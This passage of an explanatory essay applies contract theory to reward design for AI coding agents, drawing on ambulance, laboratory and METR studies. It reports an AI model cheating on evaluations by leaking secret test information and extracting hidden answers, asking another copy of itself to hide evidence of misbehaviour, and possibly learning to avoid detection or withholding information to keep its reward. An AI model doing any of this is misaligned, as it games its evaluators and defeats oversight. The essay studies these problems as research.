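A more common kind of cost is a penalty for straying from the reference model, the model from which reward training starts. Designers use it to keep the trained model fluent. As Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, explain, the system then maximises its expected reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far its output probabilities have moved. The best it can do is to produce each output $y$ with probability

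$$\rho(y) \;\propto\; \rho_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\rho_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability under the reference model and $r(y)$ is the reward. Outputs with equal rewards keep their old proportions. If the reference model includes the ownership check in nine out of ten working versions, a tests-only reward leaves that figure at nine out of ten.

We now add a reward for saved running cost, using the savings and harms from the booking example. We assume, with invented percentages, that the reference model finds the good design in 20% of its attempts and independently leaves out the check in 10%. Let $s$ be the reward for each 100 dollars saved, divided by $\beta$.

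| $s$ | Good design | Check missing | Average total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 30 |
| 0.75 | 70% | 33% | 119 |
| 2 | 99% | 86% | −106 |
| Very large | 100% | 100% | −200 |

A moderate cost weight does best, as it often did in Hart's model, but for a different reason. Hart's builder had to spend money on the shortcut, so he didn't take it when the weight was below a certain level. The penalty for moving away from the reference model creates no such threshold, because the first small step adds almost no penalty. Any reward for savings therefore makes the missing check more common. A moderate weight still helps because the good design saves more money than the shortcut, so it spreads faster.

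The answer also depends on how careful the reference model is. If it leaves out the check in half of its attempts, the average effect without any cost reward is −250. The best weight, about $s=1.5$, improves this to −188. This gain of 62 is smaller than the more careful model's gain of 89 at $s=0.75$. A very large weight lowers the careful model's average from 30 to −200 but raises the careless model's from −250 to −200, because the careless model has less protection to lose. With these figures, a careful reference model is a reason to keep the cost weight moderate, but not to set it to zero.

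The penalty also preserves faults that the reward discourages. In an example from Wang, Lin and colleagues, a model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time before training, and a user values that answer at 1 and a neutral one at 2. If the designer uses these values as the reward and sets $\beta$ to 1, the trained model still gives the left-leaning answer 77% of the time. Changing the rewards to 0 for the left-leaning answer and 3 for the neutral one reduces this to 31%. By the same reasoning, a designer who could score the ownership check might have to reward it at more than its true value. But very large rewards push the model far from the reference model and make reward hacking more likely.

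### What the designer can put in the reward

A contractor can turn down a contract, and a court has to be able to enforce it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that designers don't bargain with machines over rewards, so designers can reward anything they have recorded.

Rewarding only part of the saved cost is easier with an AI system than with a builder. Hart doubted that a court could verify the figures needed to tie a builder's pay to later running costs, but the designer of the booking agent has the server bill and can give it any weight. Dalen and Moen objected that managers who bear only part of a firm's costs spend more on perks. An AI system doesn't want perks, though earlier training may have left it with wasteful habits. Giving saved cost a small weight reduces those habits compared with giving it none.

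The designer can also reward only some savings. If the server's log separates ownership checks from searches for free rooms, the designer can leave the checks out of the bill and reward only cheaper searches. The agent then gains nothing by dropping the checks. This works only if someone thought of ownership checks beforehand and the log identifies them reliably. If the log is unreliable, the agent might label ordinary queries as checks to keep them off the bill.

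Timing also limits what the designer can record. A leak discovered six months after training can't affect the reward that produced the code. The designer can train the next model with a better reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to contracts whose parties expect to renegotiate once they know more. They also describe how something like bargaining could return. A system capable enough to foresee a change to its reward might withhold information to keep the old reward, and designers might then have to give it a reason to accept the change. In 2018 they called these ideas speculative.

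### More optimisation, more shortcuts

Hart's builder knows from the start how much each shortcut saves, but an agent in training has to happen to try a shortcut before the reward can reinforce it. If the agent makes eight attempts at each task and omits the ownership check once in 10,000 attempts, the omission will appear in about one in 1,250 groups of eight. With more training, the omission appears more often, and each time it raises the reward, it becomes more likely. A more capable agent may also think of shortcuts that a weaker one would never try.

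However, an agent that searches more also finds more good designs. Whether the extra search does harm overall depends on whether the agent runs out of improvements before it runs out of protections to remove. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which further optimisation must eventually do harm.

In their model, qualities compete for a shared resource, and full optimisation pushes every quality omitted from the reward to its minimum. This doesn't necessarily make the overall outcome worse. In their recommendation example, if the two rewarded qualities had started at 1 and the other two at 4, the total would still have risen from 10 to 14.1.

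Two conditions together guarantee a loss. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state. This is true, for instance, if value and resource use are each a sum over separate qualities, every unit of a quality uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the value that further units add per unit of resources falls towards zero. Second, at least one omitted quality must be able to fall far enough. For any level of value, complete optimisation ends up below that level if the quality's minimum is low enough.

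Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem guarantees a loss only if the possible harm is large enough. In the booking service, this second condition depends on how bad a leak can be, and a designer who hasn't measured the harm may not know whether the condition holds.

The theorem is also about optimisation run to the end. In the recommendation example, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. Training that stops early enough can therefore do good even with an incomplete reward, but the recorded score keeps rising throughout, so it doesn't show when to stop.

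Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the system to keep every omitted quality unchanged, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. This means protecting a large set of qualities that nobody has listed. The second is for the designer to keep updating the reward to cover whichever qualities currently bring the most value for the resources they use. Each step improves matters if the system lowers an omitted quality only when this frees resources for a rewarded one, and if it moves slowly enough for the designer to keep up. The designer must also know how much every quality is currently worth, including those that the reward can't yet include.

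Wang and Huang conjecture that, past some level of ability, an agent gains more by making its work hard to evaluate than by improving it. They describe their argument for this as partial. If they are right, the designer of a very capable agent, unlike the government in Hart's model, can't treat the measured part of the work as fixed.

### Regard for what nobody measures

A person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to implied terms. Law and custom fill the gaps in the contract, and someone who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose future work or feel guilty. Hart's model leaves all this out, so it probably overstates how readily a human builder takes shortcuts.

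A language model may have picked up something similar. Stańczak and colleagues note that such models absorb many signals about norms and values from their training text. A coding agent might include ownership checks simply because it learned from the code of good programmers who included them.

Wang and Huang's model makes room for this kind of regard. Their main result rests on four axioms. Work has at least two qualities, the evaluation covers fewer qualities than there are, the agent responds to the evaluation, and its effort is limited. Let $v_i$ be the true value of quality $i$ to the designer and $r_i$ its weight in the reward. The agent acts as if quality $i$ had the effective weight

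$$\tilde v_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)v_i & \text{if the evaluation covers it} \\ (1-\lambda)v_i & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's true priorities, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among the qualities. Each quality depends only on the effort $x_i$ spent on it, through a function $g_i(x_i)$ with diminishing returns.

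Suppose speed and privacy are equally valuable ($v_i=1$ for both) and the reward covers only speed ($r=1$). If $\lambda=\tfrac12$, speed has an effective weight of 1 and privacy a weight of ½. When quality is the square root of effort, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, so privacy gets 20% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%.

The proof that every omitted quality gets too little effort works by contradiction. At the agent's chosen division, one more unit of effort must bring the same weighted gain whichever quality it goes to, so $\tilde v_i\, g_i'(x_i)$ is equal for all qualities. The ratio $\tilde v_i/v_i$ is $1-\lambda$ for omitted qualities and higher for covered ones. If an omitted quality got at least its ideal effort, the other omitted qualities would too, and the covered ones would get more than their ideal effort because their ratios are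 higher. The total would then exceed the effort available.

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". That claim depends on several assumptions besides the gap in the evaluation, including that $\lambda$ is above zero. They defend this assumption by saying that training would be pointless if agents didn't respond to evaluation, but an agent can respond by learning the designer's priorities, which lowers $\lambda$.

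The assumption that total effort is fixed matters too. If rewarding speed led the agent to work two and a half times as long, the 20% of its effort devoted to privacy would equal half of the original total. Privacy would still get less than its ideal share of the longer working time, but the guests would be no worse off than if the agent had divided the shorter time ideally.

The same effort may also improve more than one quality. Tidying code might make a program faster, which the reward covers, and easier to audit, which it doesn't. A reward that overvalues speed could then make the code easier to audit than the designer would have chosen. Wang and Huang accept that such links weaken their result, but argue that some neglect remains as long as an omitted quality isn't perfectly tied to the covered ones.

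They extend the argument to evaluators that give the whole of an agent's work a single score, arguing that one number can't carry information about many qualities. This conclusion doesn't follow. If the score were the true total value of the work, the agent would divide its effort ideally despite receiving only one number. Neglect comes from leaving qualities out of the reward, and combining scores into one number doesn't by itself cause it.

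Wang and Huang propose a distortion index, $D_i=\tilde v_i/v_i$, to predict which qualities will suffer. Designers could compute it before releasing a system if they can estimate the true values and see how the reward responds to each quality. According to Wang and Huang, when the effort functions are the same for all qualities, a covered quality gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. That rule is wrong as stated, because the effort a quality gets depends on how its index compares with the others. Suppose there are three equally valuable qualities, with $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and square roots as before. The reward gives the first a weight of 1.1 and the second a weight of 10, and leaves out the third. The first quality has an index of 1.05, yet its share of the effort falls from 33% to 3.5%, because the second takes almost all of it. The index also has the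 same value, $1-\lambda$, for every omitted quality, so designers can't use it to decide which unmeasured harm to worry about most.

The main limitation for the booking service is that Wang and Huang model only neglect, so their agent never gains by directly damaging an omitted quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is closer to the shortcut because lowering an omitted quality frees resources for rewarded ones.

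The same effective weights can nevertheless be applied to the shortcut. Dropping the ownership check saves 200 and costs users 900, a net loss of 700. With a cost weight $w$, the agent's effective gain from dropping it is

$$200\,\lambda w - 700\,(1-\lambda)$$

At full cost weight, the agent drops the check if $\lambda$ is above about 0.78. At half weight, the threshold rises to about 0.88. If the missing check cost users 300, the threshold at full weight would be one third. Regard for users therefore works like the cost that Hart's builder pays for his shortcut, and a low enough cost weight can eliminate the shortcut. An agent with no regard for users ($\lambda=1$) drops the check at any positive weight.

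A designer needs to know $\lambda$ to rely on these thresholds. Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation, but they report no measurements. They also treat $\lambda$ as fixed while the agent chooses how to act. But training that keeps rewarding versions without the check may weaken the habit of including it, so an agent that starts with enough regard for users to keep the check could lose that regard during training.

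## What evidence is there that rewarding low cost damages unmeasured quality?

Testing whether rewarding low cost damages quality requires two groups that do the same work but gain different amounts from saving money, and a measure of quality that doesn't affect anyone's pay. Two economists found conditions close to these in Stockholm's ambulance service.

### Private and public ambulances

In Stockholm County, private companies run ambulances alongside a publicly owned provider. The companies bid for five-year contracts and receive an almost entirely fixed sum each year, so they keep what they save. The county monitors how quickly crews reach patients and can fine a company if an ambulance sets off late, is out of service or has no specialist nurse on board, but no fine depends on patients' health. *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) uses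 this arrangement to test the 1997 model by Hart and colleagues, in which a private operator cuts costs in ways that damage quality the contract doesn't cover.

In Stockholm, a dispatcher normally sends the nearest free ambulance regardless of who owns it, so patients and ambulance companies can't choose each other. Where patients live still affects whether they get a public or private ambulance, because public ones mostly serve the inner city and private ones the suburbs and countryside. Knutsson and Tyrefors therefore compared patients who had called from the same block, an area less than 200 metres across, and adjusted for the urgency of the call. Within a block, whether a public or private ambulance came depended on which happened to be free and close by.

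To check this, they compared the two groups of patients on 36 characteristics from before the crew arrived, such as age and earlier illnesses. Only two differed significantly at the 5% level, which is about what chance alone would produce. The data cover about a million call-outs between 2009 and 2016, and private ambulances handled almost 60% of them.

| Outcome | Place in the contract | Private compared with public |
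|---|---|---|
| Time to set off | Fines for delay | 8 seconds faster (8%) |
| Time to reach the patient | Monitored, no fine | 61 seconds faster |
| Patients left at home | None | 3.2 percentage points more (public: 10%) |
| Hospital admission within a day | None | 1.2 points fewer |
| Death within a day | None | 0.1 points more |
| Death within three years | None | 0.42 points more (average: 31%) |

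Private companies serve about 100,000 patients a year, so the last row means that about 420 more of each year's patients died within three years.

The private companies were also cheaper, at 94 euros per hour of service against 117 for the public provider. If the public provider had covered all the hours at its own rate, the county would have paid about 6.2 million euros more a year. Knutsson and Tyrefors valued the lost years of life at about 10 million euros a year, or 1.6 times that saving, even on their most cautious assumption, which counts a lost year as a tenth of a year in full health. The loss is proportional to that weight, so the saving would have exceeded the loss only if a lost year counted for less than about a sixteenth of a healthy one.

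In the 1997 model, cost cutting never does more damage than it saves. In Stockholm it apparently did, so it was a harmful shortcut of the kind Hart added in 2003. If part of the saving came from better organisation, the rest of the cost cutting did even more harm per euro saved.

### How the harm came about

Private crews seem to have judged their patients' conditions less well. They used a vague category such as "general other" 35% more often than public crews and diagnosed fewer heart and circulatory diseases. They diagnosed cardiac arrest, which is hard to miss, as often as public crews did. They also left more patients at home. The share left at home rose by 3.2 points while admissions fell by 1.2 points, which suggests that a hospital would have admitted roughly a third of these extra patients if the crew had taken them there. Most of the additional deaths were among patients left at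 home.

The county didn't pay the companies by the trip, so they earned nothing by leaving a patient at home. Knutsson and Tyrefors attribute the poorer judgement to staffing. Private employees worked longer hours for lower hourly pay, and about 21% of them left each year, compared with 13% at the public provider. The specialist nurses at private companies also had school grades about a quarter of a standard deviation lower. The companies therefore saved money through hiring and scheduling decisions that later did harm when a crew had to recognise a stroke.

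Other research makes it plausible that staffing could have such effects. Knutsson and Tyrefors cite a study of nurses' strikes in New York, during which deaths among hospital patients rose by 18%, even in hospitals that had hired temporary staff.

The evidence for the link to staffing is weaker, however, than the evidence on deaths. Some of the differences between employees are imprecise, and part of the evidence on working conditions comes from newspapers and trade unions. Good nurses may prefer public stations simply because many are in the city centre. Knutsson and Tyrefors still found the effect when they used only stations in or near the centre, and they found that nurses moved between private and public employers at about the same rate in both directions. They describe these checks as suggestive.

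### Why nobody had noticed

Knutsson and Tyrefors found the harm only when they compared neighbours with each other. Overall, a smaller share of the private companies' patients died, because those patients were younger and healthier to begin with.

Even in a perfectly fair comparison, an increase of this size is hard to detect. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, you would need about 190,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 31% to 31.42% at the 5% level. All the private companies together take about two years to serve that many. The county knew the date of every death, so the deaths were observable in the sense used earlier. The harm wasn't scoreable, because the county couldn't have used a few months of deaths to reward or fine a company. Knutsson and Tyrefors say that ideally the contracts would have covered mortality, but that this would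 take a great deal of data, credible evaluation methods and measures that providers couldn't manipulate.

The harm was also greater for patients who had not been to hospital in the two years before the study. Crews learn much about a patient by asking about earlier illnesses, so they probably miss a serious condition more easily in someone who has had none.

### What the ambulances can't settle

The study tests Hart and colleagues' claim about ownership but does not directly test bundling, because no company built a facility that another company would run. Private and public providers may also differ in ways other than how much they gain from saving money. There were only three private companies at the start of the period and two at the end, so one badly managed company could account for much of the result.

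The county also monitored speed, and private crews were faster. The findings therefore also fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, in which rewarding the measured part of a job draws effort away from the rest. The staffing evidence points to cost cutting, but it doesn't rule out that pressure to be quick made crews less careful.

Rewarding something measurable can also improve what nobody measures. Knutsson and Tyrefors mention a strict limit on how long emergency department patients in the United Kingdom could wait to see a doctor. Hospitals then admitted more patients, and deaths fell by 14%. Seeing a doctor sooner evidently helped patients. In Stockholm, the ambulance arrived a minute sooner, but this didn't make up for a worse assessment.

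Private providers don't always do worse. In Sweden, private nursing homes had lower mortality than public ones, and in Germany for-profit hospitals did at least as well as public hospitals for common diagnoses. Knutsson and Tyrefors suggest that the ambulances may be different because patients can't choose between them. A nursing home that neglects its residents may lose customers, so it has a reason beyond its contract to maintain quality. The guests in the booking example are more like the ambulance patients, since they can't see whether the service checks who is asking for a booking.

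Stockholm later changed its requirements for ambulance companies. *Procure Better*, a project that Tyrefors leads at the Research Institute of Industrial Economics (IFN), uses this change to examine whether a more expert buyer with stricter contracts can prevent the loss of quality. If so, the loss was partly due to how the county wrote the old contracts, as with the Ghanaian water contract.

### Bundled and separate contracts in the laboratory

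Hoppe, Kusterer and Schmitz (2013) tested the bundling model itself in *Public–private partnerships versus traditional procurement*. Kusterer's doctoral thesis describes the experiment in detail. For the main comparison, 176 students at the University of Cologne played for real money in a game about a public facility.

In the bundled version, one student played the government and three played companies. Each company named a price for building and running the facility, and the government chose one. The winner then decided whether to make a productive investment, take a shortcut, do both or do neither. In the separate version, three students competed to build the facility and another three to run it. The winning builder made the same two decisions but didn't pay the running cost. The students competing to run the facility saw what the builder had done before they named their prices.

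The productive investment and the shortcut each cost 4 points and lowered the running cost by 12. The productive investment also raised the government's benefit by 12, while the shortcut lowered it by 12.

| Builder's choice | Benefit | Running cost | Cost of investments | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 48 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Productive investment | 60 | 12 | 4 | 44 |
| Shortcut | 36 | 12 | 4 | 20 |
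| Both | 48 | 0 | 8 | 40 |

Hart's model predicts that a bundled company will choose both, for a total of 40, and that a separate builder will choose neither, for a total of 24. Each version had 16 groups, and each group played 20 rounds.

The bundled companies behaved almost exactly as predicted, making the productive investment in 99% of their decisions and taking the shortcut in 95%. Separate builders took the shortcut in 2.5% of their decisions. However, they made the productive investment about half the time, even though doing so reduced their earnings by 4 points and the saving went to someone else. The average total was 39.95 under bundling and 33.71 under separate contracts.

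The separate builders probably invested because they hoped the government would hire them again. The government could see what they had built, and the groups stayed the same throughout. In the last round, when there was no chance of being rehired, only one of the 16 builders made the productive investment.

Bundling did better partly because the experimenters chose payoffs for which, under Hart's model, bundling should do better. Their shortcut was also mild. It did exactly as much harm as it saved, so the only net loss was the 4 points spent on it.

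The recorded choices make it possible to work out what a worse shortcut would have done. Suppose that it had reduced the benefit by $h$ points instead of 12 and that the students had made the same choices. The average totals would have been about

$$51.4-0.95h \quad \text{(bundled)}, \qquad 34.0-0.025h \quad \text{(separate)}$$

Separate contracts would then have done better once $h$ exceeded about 19, roughly one and a half times the saving. With the choices from the last round, $h$ would have had to exceed 28. The shortcut therefore doesn't have to do as much harm for separate contracts to come out ahead if builders have some other reason to build well, such as the hope of being hired again.

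Students might have chosen differently if the harm had been greater. The shortcut gained them 8 points and took 12 from the government. Some might have hesitated to take 30 points from another student to gain 8, even anonymously.

Another 224 students played versions with subcontracting. The theory predicts that a builder who holds the main contract and pays an operator will behave like a bundled company, while a builder hired by an operator who holds the main contract will behave like a separate builder. The students' behaviour mostly fitted these predictions, which supports Hart's claim that the builder's choices depend on who bears the running cost.

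The experiment supports the part of Hart's theory about how people respond to incentives. A government can't use it to estimate how harmful the shortcuts in a real project will be, because the experimenters invented the harm. The students also knew their options in advance, unlike an agent in training.

### Code that passes its tests

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a small study of how much quality a typical reward for AI systems leaves out (*Research Update*, 2025). It gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. People had already completed these tasks, in 1.3 hours on average, and had written tests for them, which the agent couldn't see.

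The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR then reviewed 15 pieces of finished work by hand and judged none ready for the project to use as it stood. The four that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of them had poor or missing documentation. Three didn't meet formatting or similar standards, two had other problems such as verbose or brittle code, and in one the main function was still wrong.

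METR roughly estimated that a person would have needed 26 minutes on average to make one of these four usable, about a third of the time the original programmers took for a task. Apart from errors in the main function, work that passed the tests had about as many defects as work that failed them. Passing the tests therefore revealed little about other aspects of quality, though this finding rests on only four passing cases. The reviewers were also from METR, not from the projects, whose standards are unusually strict.

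METR (2026) followed this with a larger study in which the reviewers were maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes that agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 real programming problems and scores solutions with automated tests. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a change.

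Maintainers sometimes disagree, so METR also showed them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this correction, the models' scores from maintainers were still about 24 percentage points below their test scores, and maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

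The maintainers objected that some changes ignored the project's standards or were badly written, some didn't really solve the problem, and some solved it but broke another part of the program. Breaking another part of the program is closest to the harm in the booking example, because it hurts people who had nothing to do with the task.

Better test scores did not always mean more usable work. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected much of its passing work as poorly written, so the share of changes that passed both the tests and review hardly rose. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality. METR found only weak evidence that the gap between passing the tests and passing review was growing over time. When it looked only at models that had been the best of their time, the effect shrank by more than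 half and was no longer statistically significant.

METR doesn't conclude that agents are unable to satisfy maintainers. The agents had one attempt each, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made their judgement more lenient. The most recent model in the study dates from autumn 2025, and newer ones may do better.

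Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that is just as good. METR checked changes that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only one of 27 problems. In training, overly strict tests withhold reward from good work, which is a different problem from missing tests that let bad work earn the full reward.

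### Did saving effort cause these defects?

Neither METR study rewarded an agent for saving money, time or computation. The defects show that tests miss much of the quality of an agent's work, but not that rewarding low cost would make that unmeasured quality worse.

Some of the defects, such as verbose code, don't look like attempts to save effort. In one task, METR asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji in two. The agent's version includes three input checks that the human author's version doesn't have, as well as a separate helper function. An agent trying to write as little as possible would have left these out.

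Missing tests and documentation are easier to explain as saved effort, but neglect would also explain them, since the tests used to score the work did not reward including either.

A penalty for each token the agent writes would encourage it to shorten verbose code, which helps the people who maintain the code, but also to leave out documentation, which hurts them. It would therefore reward both a productive investment and a shortcut, as the server bill does in the booking example. We can't tell from METR's figures which effect would be larger.

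The size of the gap still matters when deciding whether to reward low cost. Maintainers rejected about half of what passed the tests, so an agent could lower costs in many ways that the tests wouldn't detect. If maintainers had accepted nearly all of it, the agent would have had little unmeasured quality to give up.

### When the score depends on noticing a shortcut

METR (2026) had a related problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person if the model completes tasks of that length half the time. But the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained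 the expected answer.

METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The model's estimated time horizon therefore depended mainly on how METR counted the attempts in which it caught the model cheating.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
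| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, even though the model and its attempts are the same in each row. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives such a wide range because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Based on other test results and the general trend, it believes the model is not far ahead of the best existing ones.

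The lowest figure could be too low, because it counts cheating attempts as failures and the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. It could also be too high, because any cheating that METR missed counts as a success in every row.

These shortcuts interfere with the evaluation itself, whereas the missing ownership check does not. In both cases, a scorer that doesn't detect the shortcut gives it full credit, and in training that credit would also affect the model's later behaviour.

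Finding few shortcuts is not necessarily reassuring either. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in its own use of the model, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

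### Limits on what an agent may spend

A designer can also keep costs down by limiting what an agent may spend instead of rewarding savings. Below the limit, the agent gains nothing by skipping a check. But when the limit is tight, every check uses money the agent could spend on work that earns a score. The budget then works like the shared resource in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where resources shift away from qualities the reward leaves out.

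*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) discusses how to divide such budgets among several agents working on one project. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect, for example, that a coding project with a small budget will spend less on verification than one with a larger budget. This may be sensible, but verification is also how a team would discover that its booking service shows strangers' data. They also note that a fixed limit can waste money, since an agent that reaches it may stop halfway and leave a useless answer.

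Their chapter describes an experiment that limited the agents' spending to 80%, 50% or 30% of what it would otherwise have been. In one arrangement, a language model divided the budget among the tasks. In the other, the model only estimated how much quality each task would gain from more money, and a conventional algorithm divided the budget using those estimates. With the algorithm, the agents kept more of the quality score they had reached without a limit, and this advantage grew as budgets became tighter and projects more complex.

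How much a small budget hurts therefore depends on who divides it and how. But the algorithm maximises the quality the model estimates. If those estimates leave out users' privacy, a better algorithm will move money away from privacy more thoroughly. The experiment measured only the score and didn't train any model to save money, so it can't show whether unmeasured quality suffered.

### Telling a cost reward apart from a gap in the tests

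The studies of people provide some evidence that rewarding low cost damages unmeasured quality, but the studies of coding agents don't. In Stockholm and in Cologne, the people who gained more from low costs did more damage to what the contract left out. The harm in Stockholm was real, though the groups also differed in ownership. In Cologne, the experimenters varied only the contracts, but the harm was artificial. METR's comparisons of coding agents found real defects, but no group of agents had more to gain from saving than another. METR's results would look the same if rewards for low cost were harmless, so they are evidence only that tests miss quality.

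An experiment could separate the two for the booking service. A designer would train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, with the same tests and for the same amount of time, but would also reward one copy for a lower server bill. The designer would then attack the finished programs, as *BaxBench* does, and count how often each copy leaves out the ownership check in programs that pass the tests. The attack results must not affect either copy's reward.

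If the check is missing equally often in both copies, the fault lies in the tests or in what the model learned earlier. If it is missing more often in the copy rewarded for savings, the cost reward is the likely cause. To be more certain, the designer could train more copies with different cost weights and see whether omissions increase with the weight. The designer could also leave ownership checks out of the bill, so that dropping them saves nothing, and see whether the difference disappears.

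Such an experiment needs far fewer cases than the ambulance study if the effect is large. In the invented example with a reference model, a moderate cost reward raised the share of programs without the check from 10% to 33%. By the same formula, about 50 programs from each copy would be enough to detect that increase. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take almost 4,000 from each.

Two training runs with identical rewards can produce different habits by chance. Besides testing enough programs, the designer would need to repeat the training several times with each reward and compare the variation between runs that share a reward with the difference between rewards. The designer should also check the programs for good designs, such as the small table of free rooms. A cost reward that leads to a few missing checks but makes many services much better could still be worth using, depending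 on how much harm each missing check does.

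## How does the choice change when the harm can be partly observed?

In the worked case from Hart's model, the combined reward did worst when each dollar spent on the shortcut caused six dollars of harm ($k=6$). The builder kept everything he saved and paid for none of the harm, so the net gain was −2, compared with zero under separate contracts. Now suppose someone can measure a share $m$ of the harm and charge the builder for that share.

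At full cost weight, the shortcut earns the builder $c(e)-e-m\,b(e)$, which comes to $(2-6m)e-\tfrac12 e^2$. He therefore chooses

$$e=\max(0,\;2-6m)$$

He still spends 4 on the productive investment, for a net gain of 8. The shortcut takes away $4e+\tfrac12e^2$, so the total is $8-4e-\tfrac12e^2$.

| Measured share $m$ | Shortcut $e$ at full weight | Net gain at full weight | Highest weight without the shortcut | Net gain at that weight |
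|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 0.33 | 3.56 |
| 0.05 | 1.7 | −0.25 | 0.43 | 4.45 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.42 | 0.53 | 5.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.48 | 0.73 | 6.65 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

With full weight on cost, the combined reward produces a higher net gain than separate contracts once the builder pays for about 6% of the harm. At about 17%, it also exceeds the net gain of 3.56 that a cost weight of one third achieves without any measurement. When the builder pays for one third of the harm, the shortcut disappears and the net gain is 8. The net gain still cannot reach the optimum of 9 because the builder ignores what a better building is worth to its users.

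A designer can also combine the two remedies. With cost weight $w$, the first dollar spent on the shortcut earns the builder $3w-1-6m$, so he avoids the shortcut as long as $w\le(1+6m)/3$. The last two columns of the table show the highest such weight and the net gain it brings, $12w-4w^2$. With 10% of the harm measured, a weight of 0.53 brings a net gain of 5.26, compared with 1.42 at full weight. As measurement improves, the designer can therefore raise the cost weight gradually, without having to jump from one of Hart's extremes to the other.

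A third of the harm is enough because the charge only has to match the builder's profit on the first dollar he spends on the shortcut. That dollar saves three, so his profit is two, which is a third of the six dollars of harm. Later dollars save less and do at least as much harm, so they aren't profitable either. In Hart's notation, the condition is $m\ge(c'(0)-1)/b'(0)$, and his assumption about shortcuts implies that this fraction is below one. If two shortcuts save the same amount, a smaller measured share is enough to deter the more harmful one. At $k=10$, a fifth of the harm is enough.

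The booking agent spends nothing on dropping the ownership check, so the charge for measured harm has to exceed the whole saving of 200 dollars a month. If the harm is 900 dollars a month, just over 22% of it must be measured. If the harm is 300 dollars a month, the share rises to 67%, or half that if the reward gives saved cost only half weight.

If the designer charges a quarter of the 900, or 225, the good design with the check scores highest of the four versions of the service (300), and the good design without it comes second (275). Both score well above the average of the four, so training at first makes both more common. Training starts to make the version without the check less common only when most attempts have the good design.

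### Harm that a test catches only sometimes

Attacking every finished program may take too many resources. If the designer attacks only one in ten, the agent is penalised for a missing check 10% of the time, and raising the penalty from 225 to 2,250 keeps the average penalty the same. A human contractor would still mind the change, because people dislike risking their income. Training that maximises average reward is risk-neutral, so a rare large penalty can deter the shortcut as well as a frequent small one.

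It does slow learning down. If the average charge is $a$ and the designer attacks with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the charge is

$$a\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

With $a=225$, this is 675 for one attack in ten programs and about 2,240 for one in a hundred. The average advantage of keeping the check is only 25. To bring the noise down to that level, you would have to average over about 730 programs without the check in the first case and about 8,000 in the second. With a larger penalty of 4,500 and one attack in ten, about 30 programs would be enough.

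Tests also raise false alarms. Suppose a test flags a share $h$ of the programs without the check and a share $f$ of those with it. With a penalty $F$ for each flagged program, dropping the check raises the expected penalty by $F(h-f)$, which must exceed the saving of 200. If $h$ is 60% and $f$ is 20%, the penalty must be above 500. The designer can make up for a poor test with a larger penalty as long as $h$ is larger than $f$.

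However, the training formula given earlier for coding agents undoes the correction, because it divides each attempt's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight attempts include the check and earn equal rewards, and the eighth leaves it out. The eighth has the highest reward and gets $\hat{A}=+2.65$ if nobody attacks its program, but has the lowest and gets −2.65 if an attack succeeds. It gets −2.65 whether the penalty is 2,250 or a million, because a larger penalty also enlarges the standard deviation.

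On average, the formula then favours leaving out the check unless attacks expose the omission more than half the time. A designer who relies on rare penalties should subtract the group's average reward but not divide by the standard deviation.

### Harm that no test registers

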